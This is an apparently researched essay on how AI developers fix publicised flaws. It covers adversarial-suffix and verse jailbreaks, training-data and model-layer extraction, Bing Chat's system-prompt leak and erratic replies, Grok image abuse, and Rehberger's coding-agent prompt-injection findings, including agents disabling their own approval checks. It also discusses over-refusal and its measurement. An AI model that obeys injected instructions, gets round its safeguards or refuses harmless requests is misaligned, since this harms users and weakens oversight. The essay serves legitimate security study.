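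On the day of publication, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, ran one of the printed suffixes against ChatGPT, and it worked as described. This counts against Fast Company Middle East's suggestion that the advance warning gave the companies time to block the exact attacks in the paper. According to *Defy All Defenses* (2023), a blog's copy of a WIRED report, all three companies blocked the published exploits soon afterwards, by 2 August, roughly ten days after they first heard of them.

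Zico Kolter, a co-author, then sent WIRED some new suffixes that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and told the magazine, "We have thousands of these." The fix had not stopped the attack on those two chatbots. Zou and colleagues had written on their project page that some of the exact strings would probably stop working, but that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the behaviour. Fredrikson said at the time that there was no convincing way to stop it.

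Kolter could run this test because the team had published only some of its suffixes. Metz reports that they held others back to limit misuse, but this also let them test the models on examples the developers had not already studied. The team also released its code, though, so anyone could make new suffixes, including people who wanted to misuse them.

A near-gibberish suffix can hardly be paraphrased, but the request in front of it can be reworded. Before publication, one author reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 had still refused, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them. A developer that blocked every suffix in the paper would still have had this problem.

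It's hard to tell how much of the response was due to publicity, because the private warning and the newspaper story came within days of each other. The response was quick and shallow, like that of the invented vendor in the previous section, which released an easy partial fix as soon as a flaw became public. The paper may also have had a slower effect. Somesh Jha, a Google researcher who was not an author, told Metz that it could force the whole industry to rethink how it builds guardrails.

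Other researchers kept improving the search for suffixes. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix found using a single model and a single request often works on other models and requests, so the search needn't include several models and many requests. The best of 50 suffixes made on Meta's Llama 2 bypassed refusals for 92% of harmful requests. Llama 2 is an open model, so this result isn't evidence about fixes at OpenAI or Google, but it does mean that new suffixes had become easier to make.

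### ChatGPT's training data, August to December 2023

Language models memorise some of their training text, including private details that people have left on the web. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much of this text an outsider could extract. Open models readily produced memorised text. ChatGPT seemed to produce almost none, and the researchers suspected that its training as a polite assistant hid the memorised text without removing it. They found that an endless repetitive task could make the model stop responding like a chatbot and produce ordinary web text, some of it copied word for word from its training data.

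To prove that ChatGPT had memorised the text, the researchers compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only long exact matches. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for $200 and estimated that more spending would yield over ten times as many. The attack made ChatGPT produce memorised text 150 times as often as it did in normal use.

The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August, 50 days later. It gave OpenAI 90 days, the usual period for software flaws, which ended on 28 November. In early August, before OpenAI had the report, several other people independently found the same odd behaviour and at least one posted about it, but they didn't realise that the text was training data.

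In early December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started responding to requests for this kind of endless repetition with a warning that they might break its terms of service. Blocking a type of request goes a little further than blocking a string, but it leaves the memorised text in the model. Removing the text would mean retraining the model on different data. The researchers concluded that current alignment methods do not eliminate memorisation, and warned against using language models without extreme safeguards where privacy matters.

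Nasr's team had also written that the attack worked on no other commercial model they tested. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (October 2025) cites a later result from the same group on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model strayed from its task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting text was verbatim training data, which makes the attack too expensive to be worth much. The 2025 paper also reports its own retest, in which the request was disguised to get it past filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash strayed from its task, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did not. The retest did not try to extract any data, so it shows that the trigger still exists in one company's models but not that anything leaks. GPT-5-mini is also a different model from the one Nasr's team attacked, and its resistance may have nothing to do with the 2023 repair.

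### Part of a model, through its own interface

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went after something the developers themselves wanted to keep secret. A language model chooses its next word (strictly, its next token, which may be part of a word) by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, but the model works the scores out from a much shorter list of internal numbers, usually a few thousand. If g is that short list, of length h, the scores are

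scores = W × g

where W is a table with one row for each token and h columns. W is the model's last layer, and h is one of the measurements that developers no longer publish.

Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns. If h were 3, then after three different prompts, an outsider could build the scores for any further prompt by adding multiples of the first three lists, and would know that h is 3 without seeing inside the model. The researchers did the same on a larger scale. With one open model, the number of independent lists rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the true value of h for that model, and then stopped rising. The researchers could also recover W from the same data, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

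Commercial interfaces don't show all the scores. OpenAI's showed probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, the team could work out the hidden scores. They recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5's last layer would cost under $2,000, but did not do it.

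The team told every service it knew to be vulnerable about the attack, along with several that were not vulnerable. It got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything, checked the results with the company, deleted the data, and withheld the size of GPT-3.5 at OpenAI's request. Before the paper appeared in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

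Carlini's team had listed the options and how they would affect customers. Removing the feature that makes chosen tokens more or less likely would stop the attack, but some customers use it to keep a model's output to a fixed format. Refusing requests that combine the two features would make the attack about ten times as expensive and leave each feature available on its own. The paper also describes slower versions of the attack that don't need probabilities. The best of these takes 3.7 queries for each score, compared with a quarter of a query for the most efficient version overall. The team expected that other settings might leak scores too.

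This was the only one of the three repairs that wasn't cosmetic, because it addressed the attack method itself. It applies to anyone who tries the attack, whatever prompts they use, and the variants that still work require more resources.

That is weak support for the claim that publicity forces repairs, though, because the flaw exposed the developer's own trade secret, while Schneier's argument depends on harm to outsiders. OpenAI and Google had good reason to act on a private email. Leaked training data falls between this case and a jailbreak, since it exposes both private individuals and a dataset that OpenAI keeps secret. The three repairs were better where more of the loss fell on the developer, but they were also better where the flaw was easier to fix, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

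Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same interface flaw at about the same time. Other people also came across ChatGPT's odd behaviour in August 2023, so someone else independently found two of the three flaws. Bachmeyer worries about this happening when maintainers keep a flaw secret.

### Jailbreaks that circulated for months

Most jailbreaks of that period came from forums, where people shared prompts without warning anybody. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put 100 sensitive questions to OpenAI's models in March and June 2023, using a well-known prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character. GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 100% to 96%. The prompt was public throughout those three months, but OpenAI made real progress against it only on GPT-4.

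Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them still succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI could have found them by reading the forums where people shared them. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

These models are long out of date, and both studies mostly reran known prompts, which is the easiest step of the test. Still, the companies blocked the suffix paper's strings within days, while forum prompts that anyone could copy kept working for eight months. A New York Times story about the suffixes named the companies, and the forum prompts mostly had no such coverage. If publicity made the difference, it was probably because of the press coverage and not just because the details were public, though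 the coverage also produced the shallower kind of fix.

### Verse, and an attack that came back

In November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues in Italy posted *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, which reports that models often answer harmful requests in verse that they would refuse in prose. Poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average. When the group had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, the success rate rose from about 8% to about 43%.

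*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report that The Star reprinted in May 2026, says 31 systems were tricked. The preprint reported 25 models from nine companies. The larger number may come from a later round of testing, but 25 is the one to cite for the original results.

A developer can't block verse as it blocked the suffixes, because there is no fixed string to look for. Treating every poem as suspect would bring little gain and annoy the many people who ask chatbots for poems. The automatic conversion also makes the last step of the test easy, because each new poem is a fresh instance of the method. The researchers withheld their working poems, and one of them told the Guardian that they had contacted all the companies before publishing and heard back only from Anthropic, which was reviewing the study. No company seems to have announced a change aimed specifically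 at verse. Developers may have covered it with broader safeguards since then, and a July 2026 test of more than 60 published techniques can help show whether they have.

Prompt injection provides a clearer example of a fix that failed against a variant of the original attack. In September 2025, the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions made Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and reads on the user's behalf, send private data to an attacker. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues* reports that OpenAI introduced measures that blocked the attack, but Radware then bypassed them "with modest effort" and named the revived version ZombieAgent. Academic researchers have less reason than Radware to retest a fix, because a paper showing that last year's attack still works is harder to publish than one presenting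 a new attack.

### How often researchers warn the developer

The three teams that warned developers in 2023 and 2024 were unusual, and they weren't really independent of each other, because Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote all three papers.

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks such as adversarial inputs and hidden backdoors, all published from 2019 to 2024 and found in the main archive of computational linguistics. None stated that its authors had notified a developer before publication, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all.

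Some researchers may have warned developers without saying so in their papers. Some of the 80 papers propose defences, and many attack old open models such as BERT, where it is not obvious whom to warn or what that person would do. But papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention a warning either. The survey also leaves out preprints, where much of the work on attacks appears, including the suffix paper. Lent's group feared that disclosure practices were worse in preprints.

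If the silence does mean that nobody warned the developer, then many researchers in this field practise full disclosure without having decided to, and developers may learn of a flaw only by reading the published paper. This is not very effective, because 36% of the papers came without usable code, which slows down defenders who want to reproduce the attack, and an academic paper with no press coverage puts little pressure on anyone.

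Lent and colleagues see practical reasons why researchers often publish without warning developers. Retraining a model can be too expensive to justify for one flaw, so a researcher who reports a flaw may have no fix to request. The field also rewards papers that test as many models as possible, but researchers have to write to each developer personally to warn them. The Italian group had nine companies to contact.

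One recommendation is that authors contact developers 60 to 90 days before publication and state in the paper that they did so. More time alone may not lead to a much better fix when the flaw is in the model itself. Nasr's team waited the full 90 days and Zou's team waited only a few, but in both cases the developers' known response was to block the attack in roughly its published form.

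## Blunt fixes after public embarrassment at Bing Chat and Grok

Most jailbreak papers put little pressure on developers because few people outside the field read them. Microsoft in February 2023 and Elon Musk's companies X and xAI in January 2026 faced more pressure because their chatbots misbehaved in public and newspapers around the world covered it. The companies restricted their products within days. In both cases, the first big restriction applied whether or not a request was harmful. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing Chat, and X limited image editing with Grok to paying users.

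### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before every conversation. The prompt included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to reveal it. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) uses the term prompt injection, but Liu typed the request himself, so it was closer to a jailbreak. On 9 February another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same prompt by posing as an OpenAI developer, which made it unlikely that the chatbot had invented the text.

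By Friday, Liu's original wording had stopped working. He guessed that Microsoft had only adjusted a filter, tried a different method, and got the prompt again. If Microsoft did block his wording, the fix took two days and was cosmetic, though little was at stake. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the text was genuine and said it was still adjusting these instructions.

The chatbot's behaviour in long conversations was a bigger embarrassment. On 14 February, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described replies in which Bing argued with users and seemed confused about the year. Reporters then published their own conversations with the chatbot. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of these incidents, it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. It also made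 an unfounded claim to a reporter from The Verge that it had spied on its developers through their webcams.

Microsoft first explained the behaviour on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this, and said it might add a tool for starting afresh. Two days later, Fortune (2023) cited a New York Times report that the company was considering limiting the length of conversations.

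Microsoft capped chats that same day, Friday 17 February, at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) confirms the date. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Bing would also no longer discuss itself, a third restriction that Microsoft's post didn't mention.

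Microsoft had seen trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions but set the limit at five. The cap therefore also cut short conversations that would have run six to 14 turns, a length at which the company had reported no problems. Microsoft defended the cap by pointing out that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

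Users who wanted longer chats complained straight away, and on 21 February Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many had asked for them back. It raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, explaining that it had imposed the original cap because of "a handful of cases". Three days later the daily limit went up to 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports. Microsoft then added a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative", and a counter of remaining turns. In the same release notes, it said it had improved behaviour that "would have unnecessarily constrained responses" or made the chatbot seem defensive. Microsoft was in effect admitting, only weeks after launch, that the chatbot refused too much.

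In the second week of March Microsoft allowed 10 turns per session. It raised the limit to 20 in the middle of that month and to 30 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. By then the limit was twice the length at which the trouble had started, so the cap can't have been what was preventing it. Either Microsoft had changed something else, such as the model or its instructions, or it had decided to accept the risk. In its April account of its safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft still listed the turn limit as its answer to what it called "conversational drift", but said it was evaluating other approaches. In September 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin said that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit was now mostly a way to slow down bots.

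Microsoft acted about three days after the first bad press. But Popular Science also reports that users in India had complained on a public page about similarly troubling replies in November 2022, when Microsoft was testing a version of the chatbot there. If Microsoft's engineers read those complaints, the fix took about three months, and for nearly all of that time the flaw was public but not widely known. Internal testing may not typically turn up such long sessions, as Microsoft wrote in a post on 21 February, but the complaints from India came from users.

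### Grok, January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X that users can address in public posts. Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit any image on X, according to an AFP report published by Antena 3 as *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. People used it to undress strangers in photos. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that a simple text request and a photograph were enough, so most users needed no jailbreak.

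Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as classified by Google's Gemini model. Vergnolle, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to Newswav.

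A news story had, in effect, warned X seven months earlier. The bibliography of *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind such images, lists a 404 Media story from May 2025 with a headline about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. Whatever X did in response, it still put an edit button on every picture in December.

The response in January was much faster. Ofcom, the British regulator for media and online safety, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On the day of Ofcom's deadline, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers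 could generate and edit images. Nolan (2026) reports that before the change, researchers had found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

Subscribers had given X their names and payment details, as Figueiredo (2026) mentions in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, so the paywall might have deterred people who feared being traced. Critics objected that X would still supply the images to anybody who paid. The British prime minister's office called this "insulting" to victims and said it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service, according to Holyrood. Critics also objected that the paywall didn't block all free use. Non-subscribers could still use Grok's separate app and website, and Belanger (2026) reported in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* that free editing remained possible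 on X too. A news report carried by LexisNexis did note a decline in explicit deepfakes after the change, so the measure probably had some effect.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to block a service in Britain. On 14 January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament he had been informed that X was acting to comply fully with British law. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block also covered paying users, but the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that it applied only where such editing is illegal.

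That last condition is the best evidence that regulators forced the change. A company trying to avoid fines would keep the feature running in countries whose laws allow it, as X did, but one trying to end bad publicity would have little reason to. The paywall is harder to attribute, because the press coverage and Ofcom's deadline came in the same week. Publicity also helped bring in the regulators, since Ofcom said it was acting on "deeply concerning" reports. But the May 2025 story on the same subject, which came without a regulator's deadline, had no comparable effect.

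It's doubtful whether the fix held. Also in January, 404 Media described a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says that Reuters found Grok still making such images, and that Ofcom's investigation had reached its decision phase by mid-October. In December, Vergnolle was still treating the European investigation as open, and pointed out that X had never assessed Grok in its platform risk reports. Regulators had got a restriction out of X in nine days by threatening a penalty, but many months later they had not finished deciding on the penalty. Meanwhile, a European Union ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

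### Why embarrassment favours blunt measures

When a chatbot tells a reporter to leave his wife, he can publish the transcript, and millions of people read it. There is little to publish if it ends a harmless conversation after five turns or refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, since the nurse rewords the question or looks it up elsewhere. Nobody has counted these refusals, so a company that wants the bad coverage to stop will give them much less weight than the publicized failure.

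Blunt measures are also quick to build and easy to explain. Microsoft's engineers could limit chats to five turns without knowing why long chats confused the model. Any journalist could confirm the limit in a minute, whereas checking a claim that the model had been retrained would have taken weeks.

The earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, illustrates the drawback. Suppose the developer's filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. After a scandal, the developer tightens the filter so that it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 2%. These numbers are invented.

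| | Before the scandal | After the scandal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 99 | +9 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 5,000 | about 20,000 | about +15,000 |

The developer refused about 1,670 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harmful requests are for. It would be absurd for stopping rude limericks, but most people would accept it, and probably a much worse ratio, to stop requests for help with a biological weapon.

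The table understates the benefit in one respect, because it counts requests rather than attackers. A person who keeps trying, with the same chance of success each time, gets past the first filter after ten attempts on average and past the second after a hundred. The second filter therefore gives the developer more time to notice and ban the account. Real attackers do better once they find a wording that works, because they can reuse it.

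The developer may instead calculate its risk of bad press. If every harmful answer has a 1% chance of becoming a news story, the risk per million requests is about 10% with the old filter and 1% with the new one. The new filter cuts that risk by nine tenths, and the 15,000 refusals don't enter the calculation unless customers leave over them. This is the same externality as in the software debate, but different people are harmed. A developer under pressure can shift the harm of a flaw from its own reputation to users who made legitimate requests.

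Bing Chat is a partial exception, because its users objected and Microsoft started loosening the cap after four days. Users could see the restriction, it affected all of them in the same way, and they knew whom to blame. When a classifier is made stricter, thousands of users may each see one odd refusal, and they can't tell that the threshold has changed. The pressure to loosen a classifier is therefore likely to be weaker, even when it inconveniences users more than a cap would.

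### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for these refusals with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. It also includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse, so that a model can't get a good score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. The researchers blamed an excessive focus on single words, the mistake one would expect from a model that had learned to avoid embarrassing phrases.

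A set of 250 handwritten prompts is small, and developers can easily train on it. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write a much larger one, OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't, including about 1,000 that are especially hard to judge. They found that models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of just under 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). So few developers at that time had found a way to make models refuse more harmful prompts without also refusing more harmless ones.

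Neither test measures how often ordinary users meet a refusal, since both contain only borderline cases. Developers can measure this on their own traffic. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a new set of classifiers refused 0.05% of real requests. That figure excludes refusals by the model itself, and the classifiers look for only a narrow range of dangerous subjects.

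Tests of this kind would also have missed the restrictions that users of Bing Chat and Grok faced. XSTest sends one prompt and checks whether the model answers. A chatbot that answers five questions perfectly and then ends the conversation would get a perfect score, as would an image editor behind a paywall if the tester had a subscription.

No published study seems to have measured refusals before and after a public incident and linked the difference to the publicity. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made a similar comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023, but they didn't link the change to any event, and a cautious model might rightly decline their questions. Microsoft's release notes on constrained responses are more direct evidence, though they contain no numbers. The stricter classifier that followed the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in July 2026, offered a better opportunity. Until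 someone does such a study, the claim that embarrassment causes over-refusal rests on the incentives and a few cases.

### Fixes that generalise at a lower cost

The trade-off in the table assumes that the developer keeps the same filter and only changes its threshold. A better filter can catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, and there is now decent evidence that a developer can build one from a few examples of an attack.

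*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some new jailbreaks will always get through, and tests how well a developer can defend against them after seeing only a few. A language model writes many variations on each observed jailbreak, a step called proliferation, and the developer then trains its defence on the whole collection. The most effective defence was a retrained classifier that screens requests. After it had seen one example of each type of attack, the success rate of those types fell to less than 1/240 of its previous level. For variants that the researchers had kept out of the training, the rate fell to less than a fifteenth of its previous level.

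The second figure matters more here because it comes from something like the last step of the test for a cosmetic fix. The defence worked beyond the published examples, though clearly less well on the variants than on the attacks it had seen. The team also ran each defence on ordinary chatbot conversations, so that a filter couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers gives the clearest account of how safety fixes can inconvenience users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. An early prototype held up well against people paid to attack it but refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The later version cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.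 Listing permitted subjects helped because the classifier could then be trained on examples of harmless chemistry as well as dangerous chemistry.

The 2026 version, with its 0.05%, saves effort by working in two stages. A cheap check looks at every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. The first check can then afford to be jumpy. If it flags 5% of harmless requests and the second classifier wrongly blocks 1% of those, users see a refusal rate of 0.05%, although the first check on its own would have been intolerable. (The 5% and 1% are for illustration.)

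All of these figures for real traffic come from the company that built the classifiers. They concern subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, where a developer can specify fairly precisely what to block. That would be harder for Bing's problem, which was the chatbot's tone. Grok's problem was in between, because a classifier can recognise a request to undress someone but can't tell from a photograph whether the person has agreed.

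Better filters also take time. Sharma's team needed a failed prototype and thousands of hours of testing, while Microsoft had a few days to respond as reporters called. A turn limit is reasonable in that situation, provided that the developer later replaces it. User complaints pushed Microsoft to do so. X kept its paywall and added a more targeted block after five days, when Ofcom's investigation was already open.

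## The Month of AI Bugs, August 2025

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, ran a month of publicity that, unlike the news coverage of Bing Chat and Grok, was planned well in advance. He published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, nearly all about flaws in AI products. Because he had told most of the vendors months earlier, many of these flaws have dates for the private report, the repair and the publication.

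### The campaign and its rule

In his announcement, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger said the campaign's main purpose was to raise awareness of new kinds of flaws in AI agents, especially coding agents. He hoped that developers would learn to spot common mistakes and that users would ask vendors whether a product could be made secure at all. He didn't list faster repairs as a goal, but he complained that vendors kept adding risky features while leaving older flaws unfixed.

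The researcher H D Moore used a similar format in July 2006, when he published a browser flaw every day for his Month of Browser Bugs. Rehberger doesn't mention Moore in his announcement and dates his own idea to 2023, when ChatGPT gained plugins and many of them turned out to be insecure.

His rule was to report each flaw privately and publish it after a deadline, but the deadline varied. He cited the usual 90 days in one case and "120+ days" in another. He waited about 12 weeks for the code editor Windsurf but only 53 days for OpenAI's Codex, because OpenAI had already closed his report.

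In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts and found that every attack started by exposing an AI system to text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in someone else's code. Integration flaws determined what the attacker could do next. Some agents displayed images from any web address, and the address could carry stolen data to the site's owner. Some ran certain commands without asking the user, including commands that could send data out. Others could edit their own settings to turn off user approval of commands.

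### Who repaired what

The table covers 24 of the 29 posts that Rehberger lists in *Wrap Up*. It leaves out the posts on Anthropic's file server, research agents in general, the agents Manus and Cline, and AgentHopper, his demonstration of an AI virus. Amazon's repair dates come from *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), by its cloud business, AWS. Dates are in 2025 unless the table gives another year.

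| Product | Kind of flaw | Reported | Published | Fixed | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Leaks chat history | October 2024 | 1 August | No known fix | No news on a repair |
| ChatGPT Codex | List of approved websites too broad | 10 June | 2 August | No known fix | Closed the report the same day |
| Cursor | Leaks data through diagrams | 30 June | 4 August | 29 July | Repaired it; CVE-2025-54132 |
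| Amp | Agent can change its own settings | Early July | 5 August | Within days | Repaired it promptly |
| Devin (3 posts) | Runs malware, leaks secrets, exposes files | 6 April | 6–8 August | No known fix | Acknowledged the report, then silence |
| OpenHands (2 posts) | Leaks access tokens, runs malware | 13 March | 9–10 August | No known fix | Replied on 9 August |
| Claude Code | Leaks data through approved commands | 26 May | 11 August | 6 June | Repaired it; CVE-2025-55284 |
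| GitHub Copilot | Agent can change its own settings | 29 June | 12 August | 12 August | Already knew of it; CVE-2025-53773 |
| Google Jules (3 posts) | Leaks data, runs malware, obeys invisible text | May | 13–15 August | No known fix | None known |
| Amp (2 posts) | Obeys invisible text, leaks data through images | 14 June | 16–17 August | Quickly, no exact date | Repaired both |
| Amazon Q | Leaks data through approved commands | 5 July | 18 August | 29 July | Repaired it; no CVE |
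| Amazon Q | Runs an attacker's commands | 4 July | 19 August | 17 July | Asked for a delay, then refused a CVE |
| Amazon Q | Obeys invisible text | 5 July | 20 August | 17 July | Repaired it; no CVE |
| Windsurf (4 posts) | Leaks data, obeys invisible text, lacks controls on tools | 30 May | Late August | No known fix | Acknowledged the reports, then silence |
| Kiro | Agent can change its own settings | 15 July | Late August | 1 August | Repaired it; no CVE |

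If each post counts as one flaw, vendors had fixed nine of the 24 flaws before Rehberger published them, and Microsoft fixed a tenth, in Copilot, on the day he published it. There is no record of a vendor fixing any of the other 14 afterwards.

Five of the ten companies in the table had repaired all their flaws: Anthropic, AWS, Cursor, Microsoft and Sourcegraph (which made Amp). The other five, All Hands AI (OpenHands), Cognition (Devin), Google, OpenAI and Windsurf, had repaired none. The difficulty of the repairs doesn't fully explain the difference. Rehberger's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes a leak through images that Sourcegraph quickly closed. Devin, OpenHands and Google's Jules leaked data in the same way, and there is no sign that their makers quickly closed the leak.

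Seven of the ten repairs have exact dates. They took 11, 12, 13, 17, 24, 29 and 44 days, a median of 17. The 29-day repair was Cursor's, which was finished in a week, but according to *Cursor IDE*, users had to wait for the next major version. Rehberger gives later dates than AWS for two of the Amazon repairs, and using his would raise the median to 24. Sourcegraph's three repairs lack exact dates, but including them would probably lower the median.

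The 44 days for Copilot are a minimum because, according to *GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft told Rehberger it was already tracking the flaw. Rehberger writes that two other researchers had also found it.

The median also leaves out every flaw that remained unfixed. Arora's team avoided this mistake by using the hazard rate. Unless some vendors fixed flaws without announcing it, more than half of the 24 flaws were still unfixed ten weeks after Rehberger reported them.

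### Eleven days at Anthropic, 148 at All Hands AI

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs most commands. Rehberger noticed that a few ran without it, and in *Claude Code* he describes finding the full list in the program's code. He then asked the agent which of these commands an attacker could abuse, and it picked out four that contact other computers on the internet. Instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent read a password and send it out with one of these commands. The model refused an explicit request for the password, but a vaguer one worked.

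Rehberger reported this on 26 May and suggested removing the four commands from the list. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 and told him on 6 June that it was fixed. Claude Code updates itself, so most users probably had the fix long before he published on 11 August. MITRE's CVE entry, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), appeared on 16 August, five days after his post.

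OpenHands is a coding agent whose chat window displayed images from any website. In *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, Rehberger shows how a web page could use this to steal a token that gives access to the user's code. The model at first refused to send the token, and OpenHands also masked tokens in its output, but he got past both defences. He suggested that OpenHands load images only from trusted sites, or ask the user first, as some other products did.

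He reported the flaw to All Hands AI on 13 March and wrote again a week later, but got no response. On 30 March he opened a public ticket saying that nobody was handling security reports, and someone then confirmed that the company would look at his. He dropped the flaw from a conference keynote because it was still unfixed. On 18 June, after the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed, he asked again and got no reply. On 10 July he told the company that he would publish in August. He published on 9 August, 148 days after the report by his count, and the company answered him the same day. He thought the timing might be a coincidence, or that the company might be responding to an email he had sent the day before.

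Answers came soon after the public ticket and the published post, while most of his private messages got none. Neither the ticket nor the post seems to have led to a fix. The image flaw should have been fairly easy to fix. The flaw in his next post, *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, was harder because the agent downloaded a malicious program from a website and ran it, and developers use coding agents partly because they can download and run programs.

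### The following year

Rehberger had withheld the exact prompt for one working attack. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he said he would publish it once OpenAI had fixed the flaw, and he hadn't added it by January 2026. His posts on Devin and OpenHands also recorded no fix in early 2026. This is weak evidence that the flaws were still open, because he may not have checked again.

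Other researchers kept finding similar problems. In November 2025 *HackedGPT*, a report by the security company Tenable, described seven flaws and attack techniques, some of which could again expose a ChatGPT user's memories and chat history. OpenAI had addressed some of the seven by then, according to The Hacker News (2025). A month later The Hacker News (2025) covered more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools.

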